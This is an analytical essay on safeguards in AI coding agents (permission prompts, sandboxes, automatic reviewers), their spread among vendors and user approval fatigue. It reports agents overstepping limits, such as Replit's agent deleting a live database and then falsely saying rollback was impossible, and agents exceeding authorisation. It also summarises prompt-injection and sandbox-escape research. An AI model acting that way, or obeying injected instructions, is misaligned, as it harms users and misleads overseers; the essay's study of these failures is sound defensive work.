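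AIRQ's headline number is easy to misread. It combines three quantities: how exposed the agent is to attack (A), how much damage a hijacked agent could do (B), and how strong the agent's defences are (D).

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A buyer who treated the AIRQ score as a safety grade could choose the more dangerous product. For example, two hypothetical agents might both have an A of 5. One has adequate defences (D = 7) and can do little damage (B = 3), so it scores 3. The other is poorly defended (D = 4) and can do a lot of damage (B = 8), and it scores about 6.3. The more dangerous agent scores higher because AIRQ treats potential damage as a measure of capability, and the score is meant to express how much capability an organisation can take on for a given level of defence.

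Tests that attack the products are more informative. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues used poisoned MCP tools to run four attacks against seven applications. The attacks were designed to read credentials, log the user's activity, create a phishing link, and download and run a script. All four worked on Cursor, although the credential-reading attack needed the user's approval. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, blocked the credential-reading attack but ran the remote script. Four applications, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, refused to run the script.

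Those refusals came from the models. Cline and Continue, another open-source assistant, blocked the file-reading attack when running Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their success was partly due to Anthropic's model and might disappear if a user chose another. Cursor ran a mixture of models under its default setting. Because the results are for each product combined with a model, they don't show a buyer how much protection the product itself adds.

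The same problem affects direct comparisons between Codex and Claude Code. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), *CARI* (2026) and *Beyond the Payload* (2026) all tested both products with prompt injection, but each ran the two products on different models.

| Test | Attack success on Codex | Attack success on Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedClaw* | 23.3% (GPT-5.4) | 16.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| *CARI* | 61.3% (GPT-5.4-mini) | 58.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
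| *Beyond the Payload* | Highest of the agents tested (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) | Lowest of the agents tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Claude Code comes out ahead on security every time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In *AutoRedClaw*, it completed only 36.7% of its tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex. An agent that did nothing would resist every attack, so a buyer needs both the security and completion figures. The security gap in that row is also small. If the test used 30 cases, as the paper's other tests did, the difference is seven successful attacks versus five. The gap was much larger, at 63.3% versus 13.3%, when the malicious instructions were in the project file that tells the agent how to behave.

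*CARI* partly separates the product's effect from the model's. The same attacks succeeded 98.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran inside a simple research agent, and 58.7% when it ran inside Claude Code. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% inside Codex. Both products seem to add protection, but some attacks still succeeded every time. Success rates fell most for attacks whose text contained openly suspicious commands, so these results can't show whether the products resisted the harmful action or only the wording.

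*Beyond the Payload* also reports a finding that may be more useful to a developer than the ranking. In every combination tested, attacks succeeded most often, and the agent raised the fewest alerts, when the user had asked it to run tests, which is one of the most ordinary requests a developer makes.

These tests could help a buyer rule out a product with an obvious vulnerability, but they aren't good enough to rank two close competitors. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 has an attack-success rate of 16.7% in one test and 58.7% in another, so the choice of attack can matter far more than the difference between products. Buyers also can't yet compare the rates that makers publish for their own agents, because each maker chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and the settings. A low rate may just be the result of an easy test. Anthropic has itself called for shared evaluations.

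### Accidents as a substitute

Buyers who can't judge a safeguard in advance may notice when one fails in public. If buyers respond mainly to these failures, companies would adopt safeguards in response to accidents, and it wouldn't matter much which company had the best practices beforehand.

The best-known accident happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where users build and run apps with an AI agent. The agent deleted data from the live database of an app belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to leave the code alone. It then falsely told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported. The app was a demonstration, but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

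Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and the live app, so the live data was protected only if the agent followed instructions. In a post on X quoted by Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the automatic separation of development and live databases to prevent such a deletion "categorically". He also promised better rollbacks and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit's documentation now describes the two databases as running on different infrastructure, and the live one opens as read-only in the company's database tool.

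The accident clearly led Replit to change a default quickly, but it is much less clear whether rivals changed anything in response. Companies that make terminal agents mostly don't host their customers' databases, so they couldn't have copied the main fix, which was to keep test data apart from live data. That separation was standard practice in software engineering long before AI agents, so Replit was adopting an existing convention.

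Security flaws in two other products led to narrower repairs. Both flaws let attackers use a user's earlier approval to run something the user had never agreed to. Huang and colleagues describe how Gemini CLI let users list commands that could run without a prompt. An attacker could disguise a malicious command as a listed one, such as a simple text search, until Google fixed the problem in version 0.1.14. In Cursor, a flaw called MCPoison let an attacker exploit a user's one-time approval of an MCP configuration to keep running code on the machine. Cursor released fixes, including version 1.3.

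The fixes don't seem to have led to a wider convention. Cursor 1.6.45, which came after the fix, failed all four tests in November 2025. None of the seven applications in that study systematically scanned tool descriptions for malicious instructions before accepting them, although attacks through these descriptions were well known by then.

Replit's accident also can't explain where the main safeguards came from, because Copilot's permission prompts, Codex CLI's sandbox and OpenAI's decision to launch its cloud agent offline all came before Replit's agent deleted the data. An earlier accident could still have influenced those choices, and three incidents are too few to be sure. But they fit a pattern in which companies add the basic safeguards before anything goes badly wrong, and accidents lead them to repair specific holes in their own products.

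Accidents are also a poor guide for buyers. A popular agent has more chances to fail and attracts more researchers than an obscure one, so a buyer who counted incidents would tend to favour products that few people had used or tested. AIRQ has the same bias, because it lowers an agent's score for published vulnerabilities but doesn't raise the score if there are none, for the reasonable reason that nobody may have looked.

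### How far visibility reaches

Buyers can check the first two of the four levels of spread, availability and defaults, fairly well. However, even a default can differ from its label, as with Claude's "Needs approval" setting.

Buyers mostly can't see whether people keep a safeguard on. Makers hold the usage data, and an administrator can at best see what happens inside one organisation. The version a company tests before buying may also differ from the one its staff use. AIRQ found that differences in configuration could change a single platform's score by more than the gap between classes of agent.

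The last level, whether the safeguard works, is the hardest for buyers to see. Some evidence exists for a few well-studied products, but it goes out of date quickly and doesn't distinguish between close rivals. In the model's terms, q is high for the existence of a permission prompt or a sandbox and low for its quality, which is the problem Akerlof described. Many buyers may not check even what is easy to see. Eugene Neelou, who leads AIRQ, told Help Net Security that coding agents are self-serve products that "usually bypass procurement gates".

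## What it costs to copy permission prompts, sandboxes and automatic reviewers

In the model of a rival's choice, c stood for the cost of building a safeguard. For real coding agents, that cost depends on which safeguard the rival copies and how well it wants the copy to work. A permission prompt takes little engineering, a sandbox takes more, and an automatic reviewer costs money every time it runs. For all three, a version that looks right in a demonstration is much cheaper than one that withstands an attack.

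### Permission prompts and their rules

When Claude Code launched in February 2025, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) calls this "the simplest possible defense". OpenAI chose almost the same rule for Codex CLI in April 2025. According to an early OpenAI guide, in the default mode, Suggest, the agent could read any file in the project but needed approval for all edits and for any command that did more than read files.

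Users can reduce the number of prompts by writing rules, which the agent's program checks before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks a matching command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run without one. A developer might allow any command that starts with "npm run" so that the agent can start the project's own scripts.

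Any competent team could build permission prompts with rules for which commands to allow, but a rule matches the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. A user who allows every command beginning with "python" has allowed any program the agent can write in Python. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done this.

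The text in the prompt can also mislead. In August 2026, over seventeen months after Claude Code's launch, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had fixed flaws that let part of a command bypass the permission checks and let invisible characters keep part of a command out of the approval dialog. Another company could copy the dialog quickly, but it would have to find similar flaws in its own code.

### Read-only planning

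A read-only mode lets an agent inspect a project and propose a plan without changing anything. Claude Code had one, called plan mode, by July 2025, judging by ClaudeLog's collected release notes. OpenAI's documentation *Sandbox & approvals* (August 27, 2025) suggests Codex's read-only mode to users who want to chat or plan first. By June 2026, Codex also recommended this mode for folders without version control, presumably because unwanted changes there are harder to undo.

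This is probably the easiest safeguard to copy, because the maker mostly has to withhold abilities that the agent already has. Users choose it for one stage of the work and then leave it, so it adds little friction but protects only that stage.

Codex's read-only mode and Claude Code's plan mode are similar features, but they are enforced differently. Read-only mode is a sandbox setting, so the operating system stops a command that unexpectedly tries to write. Plan mode is a permission mode, so it depends on Claude Code's own checks unless the user has also turned on the sandbox.

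### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, regardless of the command's text. The agent's program has the operating system start the command under restrictions that also apply to every process the command starts.

On macOS, the makers use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. The agent gives it a profile listing what the command may do. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a command with its own restricted view of the computer's files. Landlock, a kernel feature, limits which files a process can open or change. Seccomp filters a process's requests to the kernel, such as a request to open a network connection.

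The usual policy lets a command read much of the disk but write only to the project and temporary folders, and it blocks network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. If only the network were limited, the agent could alter the system, escape from the sandbox and regain network access.

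Some commands need the internet, for example to download a package. Claude Code's sandbox sends their traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list and asks the user about new ones. Codex keeps the network off and asks for approval when a command needs network access.

Codex CLI had a sandbox well before Claude Code did. Its early guide describes using Seatbelt to sandbox commands on macOS, with outgoing connections blocked. On Linux there was "no sandboxing by default", and OpenAI recommended running the agent inside a container. According to the guide, every command was confined in Full Auto mode, which users had to select.

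By August 27, 2025, OpenAI had changed the default to a mode called Auto. Codex could now edit files and run commands in the project folder without approval, but needed approval to work outside it or use the network. Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox on October 20, 2025, about six months after Codex CLI launched and almost eight weeks after the new default was documented. Anthropic was therefore the follower on this safeguard.

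The gap in defaults has lasted longer. As of October 2026, Anthropic lists Claude Code's sandbox as "off by default". Once a user turns it on, it covers only shell commands, not the agent's own file tools or local MCP servers. On Windows it works only through a Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic describes the sandbox as denying network access by default, but this applies only after the user turns it on.

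OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on by default and also works directly on Windows. Cursor and the code editor Zed also run terminal commands in a sandbox by default.

In the model's terms, Claude Code's sandbox is a feature that Anthropic shipped turned off. Anthropic has described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and some tools don't work inside the boundary. OpenAI and Cursor face the same problems but turned their sandboxes on. They also used them to let commands run without prompts, so the sandboxes added convenience as well as protection. The model predicted that a rival would turn on such a feature for commercial reasons alone. Claude Code's sandbox can also replace prompts, but Anthropic eventually chose an automatic reviewer to do that.

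### The automatic reviewer

Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer, a second model that decides in the user's place, in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post of March 25, 2026, the company explains how it handles a proposed action:

1. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without a review. Users can undo those edits through version control.
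2. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to the reviewer unless a narrow allow rule already covers them. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands.
3. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If it would block the action, the same model considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it stops and turns to the user.

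The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the files and pages so that instructions hidden in them couldn't reach the reviewer. A separate scanner checks them before the agent reads them and adds a warning if anything looks like prompt injection.

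Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. An agent is overeager when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
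|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts unnecessary blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted that trade, and by its figures the two stages together catch about 83% of overeager actions.

The other 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed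 its drawbacks.

Anthropic says that a user who had turned off all permission prompts is much safer with the reviewer, but that one who reads every prompt carefully is arguably worse off. Newer results look better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one test, and that its miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. But these tests used different cases, so they don't show how far the 17% has fallen.

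OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in late April 2026. It checks only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly because they go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. In a test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but the cases were artificial, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 83%. OpenAI also found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and it warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

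Cursor had a similar feature by June 26, 2026, according to a copy of its documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and the remaining calls go to a reviewer.

In Codex and Cursor, the sandbox contains most commands and the reviewer handles the exceptions. Claude Code turned its reviewer on by default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, but left its sandbox off. With these defaults, no sandbox limits the damage if the reviewer wrongly approves a command. Anthropic had written in May that the reviewer was a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". In the same account, Anthropic also described the reviewer as a way to compensate where no sandbox is available, but on most developers' machines a sandbox is available and turned off.

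A reviewer also costs more to copy than a sandbox, because each review requires another call to a model. According to Trębacz and colleagues, more powerful models are better at spotting risks and judging what the user wanted, so a good reviewer is likely to cost more to run than a poor one. Anthropic decided in August 2026 to stop charging its subscribers for these calls. A rival that rents its models from another company may find it harder to do the same.

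An automatic reviewer's design is easy to copy because Anthropic described its reviewer in detail and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's full policy in the open-source Codex repository. The test cases are harder to obtain. Anthropic's 52 examples of overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so a company needs many users and good records to collect its own.

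Two products with the same kind of reviewer can therefore protect users to different degrees. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

Those results are less informative about the reviewers than they look. Without the reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks against the Claude models succeeded, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. In Codex, the attack success rate fell by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, but the sandbox may account for some of that drop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

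### Copying or independent invention

The documented dates give this order:

| Safeguard | Product | Available | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | GitHub Copilot agent mode | February 6, 2025 (preview) | Yes |
| | Claude Code | February 24, 2025 (preview) | Yes, until the reviewer replaced it on some plans in August 2026 |
| | Codex CLI | April 2025 | Yes; later only for actions beyond the sandbox |
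| Read-only planning | Claude Code | By July 2025 | No |
| | Codex | By August 27, 2025 | No, but recommended for some folders by June 2026 |
| Sandbox | Codex CLI | April 2025, macOS only | At first promised only in Full Auto mode; yes by August 2025 |
| | Claude Code | October 20, 2025 | No, still off in October 2026 |
| | Cursor | Version 2.0, late 2025, on macOS | Yes by May 2026 |
| | Zed | By August 2026 | Yes |
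| Automatic reviewer | Claude Code | March 2026 (preview) | From August 14, 2026, on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| | Codex | Late April 2026 | No, as of June 2026 |
| | Cursor | By June 26, 2026 | One of several modes |

Among these products, GitHub's was the first with a permission prompt, OpenAI's was the first with a sandbox, and Anthropic's was the first with a publicly released automatic reviewer, so no company led on all three.

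Anthropic and OpenAI probably developed their automatic reviewers in parallel. OpenAI released its version about a month after Anthropic, but it develops Codex in public, and the code shows that work had started earlier. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026) was already revising an experimental "Automatic approval review" on March 9, more than two weeks before Anthropic's post. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) gives March 13 as the date when the feature joined the main code, which doesn't quite fit Cunningham's revision but is still before the post. Two weeks is also a short time for Anthropic to have copied the idea, built it and tested it on thousands of actions.

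The companies' stated reasons support this. Anthropic says it introduced both its sandbox and its reviewer to address approval fatigue. Cursor gives the same reason for its sandbox, adding that the problem gets worse when engineers run several agents at once. Trębacz and colleagues argue that too many prompts drive users to turn off protection. The companies cite a problem they had seen among their own users, and none mentions having to match a competitor. Companies may not admit to imitating a rival, but a shared problem is enough to explain similar solutions.

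Companies appear to pay some attention to their rivals' safeguards. Cursor's reviewer has the same name as OpenAI's, which suggests that at least the label spread from one to the other. By August 2026, Anthropic was publishing test results that compared its reviewer with Codex's by name. A race to the top depends on competitive pressure, and losing such a comparison gives a company a reason to improve its safeguard.

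Direct reuse of code would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic tried to encourage it. In October 2025 it released the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as open source and invited other developers to build it into their agents.

The main rivals have their own implementations instead. OpenAI had a sandbox before Anthropic released its sandbox code. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. OpenAI later switched to bubblewrap on Linux, which Claude Code also uses, but both companies could have chosen the same established tool independently. Cursor's sandbox uses Seatbelt and Landlock, and Zed's uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. None of the three companies says it built on Anthropic's package.

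The sandboxing tools these products do share are much older than coding agents. Cursor notes in *Agent Sandboxing* that Chrome and Apple's own applications also use Seatbelt for sandboxing. Apple and the developers of Linux had already built the most difficult parts, which kept c low for every maker of coding agents, whether or not anyone went first.

### Where Anthropic's safeguards failed

Anthropic's account of May 2026 is useful here because it describes failures in safeguards that looked complete from outside.

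When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, an attacker could put a command in the project's settings, which Claude Code read at startup. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore such settings until the user had agreed. The *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for another flaw of this type on February 24, 2026. Any rival could see the trust question, but the mistake was in what Claude Code did before the user answered it.

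A second failure involved the desktop agent Claude Cowork, which ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet domains. Anthropic's own domain had to be approved for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

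According to InfoQ (2026), approving a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Anthropic added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. A rival that copied the idea of a domain list could easily have the same gap if an approved service also stores files for other people.

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt contained routine steps and a hidden instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. Defences in the model were little help because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably stop such an attack. Claude Code's sandbox sets those limits, but users have to turn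 it on. By August, Anthropic had also designed its automatic reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside, which may catch some attacks of this kind.

According to Anthropic, the standard components, including the software that runs virtual machines and the Linux seccomp filter, held up in all of its products. The flaws were in the code it had written around them, such as the proxy that checked domains. A rival can get the strongest parts of a sandbox for free from the operating system, but it has to write this kind of surrounding code itself.

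A maker that copied only the general rule, which limits commands to writing in the project folder, would leave a way out of the sandbox. The folder usually contains a subfolder named .git, which holds the project's version history and can also hold scripts that later run outside the sandbox. Codex keeps this subfolder read-only by default. Zed is stricter and doesn't let the agent even request permission to write there.

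Stronger isolation also caused new problems. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at startup made the product unusable, so it moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security departments found that their monitoring tools couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. A rival copying this design would have to deal with both problems after getting the sandbox to work.

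Publishing failures helps others avoid them. Willison (2026), who often complains that makers of sandboxes document them poorly, praised Anthropic's account in a post of May 30 and wrote that it is hard to know how far to trust a product without such detail. Rival engineers can learn from the same account, and publishing it may be a more useful contribution by a first mover than the safeguard itself. Competitors could already see that Claude Code had a trust dialog, but not that code could run before the dialog appeared.

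### Instruction files and skills

If the burden of safety slowed copying, features without that burden should have spread faster. Three such features allow a rough comparison: MCP, which OpenAI decided to support about four months after its release; project instruction files, in which developers tell an agent how to work on their code; and skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them.

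The first Codex CLI read instructions from a file called codex.md, while Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed Codex documentation pages for AGENTS.md, a name that isn't tied to one product, and for skills, which Anthropic had introduced in October 2025. OpenAI therefore took at most eight months to adopt skills.

The safeguards spread about as quickly as ordinary features. Anthropic added a sandbox six months after Codex CLI came out, and OpenAI released its reviewer about a month after Anthropic released one. There are too few cases for a precise comparison, and some of the dates show only that a feature existed by then. Still, there is no sign that companies added optional safeguards more slowly than ordinary features.

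Reading an instruction file interrupts nobody, so an agent can do it by default whenever one is present. But a sandbox can break a developer's tools, and Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default a year after its release.

Ordinary conventions also benefit more from a common format. A tool written for MCP works with many agents, and a developer can reuse one instruction file across products that recognise it, so each new adopter makes the format more useful to everyone else. Safety settings have no common format. Claude Code keeps its rules in its own settings file, Codex uses a different configuration language, and Cursor divides its rules between two more files. A team that has decided which folders and domains its agent may reach has to rewrite those limits for each product.

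## Whether convenience strips the safeguards out of coding agents

Permission prompts are easy to copy, and most of the main coding agents had them by mid-2025. Getting users to keep paying attention to them has been harder. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips every prompt, even though prompts were still the default.

Most measurements of how developers treat permission prompts come from Anthropic, which published several of them to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer. It therefore had a reason to make prompts look bad. Independent evidence is more limited, but most of it also indicates that developers' attention to the prompts fades.

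### From reading to clicking

Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic. Most operations needed approval, so a developer could face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, usually in the middle of other work.

According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of prompts in March and May 2026, and 97% in August. The approval rate seems to have risen, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured the same kinds of users each time.

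A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a developer who reads every one will still approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so people do push back when something seems worth reading. The comparison is a bit loose, since a developer may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

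A better test is to hide a dangerous request among ordinary ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

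The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain why five in six people approved a dangerous command near the start. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code or passwords were at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work. They may also have already been in the habit of clicking to approve prompts.

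Many users write rules that stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a general interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule. About half of users had effectively switched off the check on commands in the first case, and about a quarter in the second. Most of them probably just wanted to run a script without another interruption.

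The final step is auto-approve, where users let every action through automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

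Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes off track. That seems plausible, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But interrupting only helps if the developer notices the problem in time, and a command that uploads a password can finish almost instantly. Anthropic also doubts that this kind of supervision will work well for people running several agents at once. The comparison has a selection problem too, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay and may have trusted it more from the beginning.

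### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see how common the interviewees' habits were. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
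|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse to give blanket permission | 22.4% |
| They grant permission more readily in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the groups overlap. The interviews show more clearly why people stop reading. One developer found it exhausting to check every request. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a while because the requests all looked alike. Deadlines made this worse. A developer with three hours to deliver something described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

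The 47.7% who say they read carefully are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who caught a dangerous command. The two groups are different, and a person can read a command carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. But people also tend to overstate their diligence, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than the 33.6% who admit it. They recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so the sample may include unusually many people with strong opinions about permissions.

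In principle, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. But developers can easily breach these limits by accident. In Claude Code without a sandbox, a rule allowing all Python commands lets the agent read any file the developer can, including passwords they would have refused to share.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. This seems to me a fair criticism of the "don't ask again" button, which turns one click by a tired user into a standing rule. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that skips all prompts.

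### Fewer prompts, but no more care

If fatigue were the whole problem, people who saw fewer prompts should make better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) bears on this with an experiment on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

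One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and using private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
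|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action (34 people) | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic reviewer (44) | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own rules (35) | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Its difference from the group with its own rules remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the reviewer group did not.

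The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" instead of deciding in advance. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of it. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Perhaps writing the rules also made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although they rated their control no higher than the other groups did.

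The result for the automatic reviewer matters more for coding agents. The reviewer flagged every case of overreach, but participants still let almost half of them through. If a reviewer refers flagged actions to the user, its protection therefore depends on the user's answer. Claude Code's reviewer usually has the agent look for a safer route instead, so a tired developer has fewer of these decisions to make.

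Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes can't reproduce the fatigue of a working day, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Nothing real was at stake either, and some of the overreach was mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.

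Still, Yan's participants refused about 60% of the overreaching requests when they saw every action, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Yan's described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, whereas a coding agent often shows a shell command. Overreach also made up seven of the 18 requests, so participants were often reminded that a request might be bad. Such requests are rare in ordinary coding. Prompts might remain effective if they were readable and appeared only when the stakes were high.

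### How the products let users skip prompts

All the main coding agents offer some way to avoid prompts, but the protection left afterwards varies a lot.

| Option | Date | On by default? | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: Auto | By August 2025 | Yes | Sandbox, with prompts for actions beyond it |
| Claude Code: sandbox | October 2025 | No | Limits on files and network for shell commands |
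| Cursor: sandboxed commands | Version 2.0, late 2025 | Yes by May 2026 | Sandbox without network access |
| Claude Code: skip all permissions | By March 2026 | No | None from the permission system |
| Claude Code: auto mode | Preview March 24, 2026; general release July 10 | Since August 14, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Automatic reviewer |
| Zed: sandboxed terminal | By August 2026 | Yes | Limits on writing and network access |

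Users turn on the riskiest option in Anthropic's table with a plainly named flag, --dangerously-skip-permissions. Anthropic calls the option "unsafe in most situations", but the warning evidently doesn't deter many people. Codex has a comparable mode called Full Access. Cline is more selective and lets users choose which categories of action to approve automatically, according to *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026).

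Users can also go back to stricter settings. Cursor kept an "Ask Every Time" option when it introduced its sandbox, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Telling the agent to ask first does not replace any of these settings. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. With a permission prompt, the program running the agent blocks the action until the user answers.

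### Fewer interruptions as a selling point

Makers of coding agents advertise convenience. When Cursor described its sandboxing on February 18, 2026, it began by promising fewer interruptions and better security. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it said its own default prompts kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. By August it was telling customers that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, but it didn't say whether those users were already more productive.

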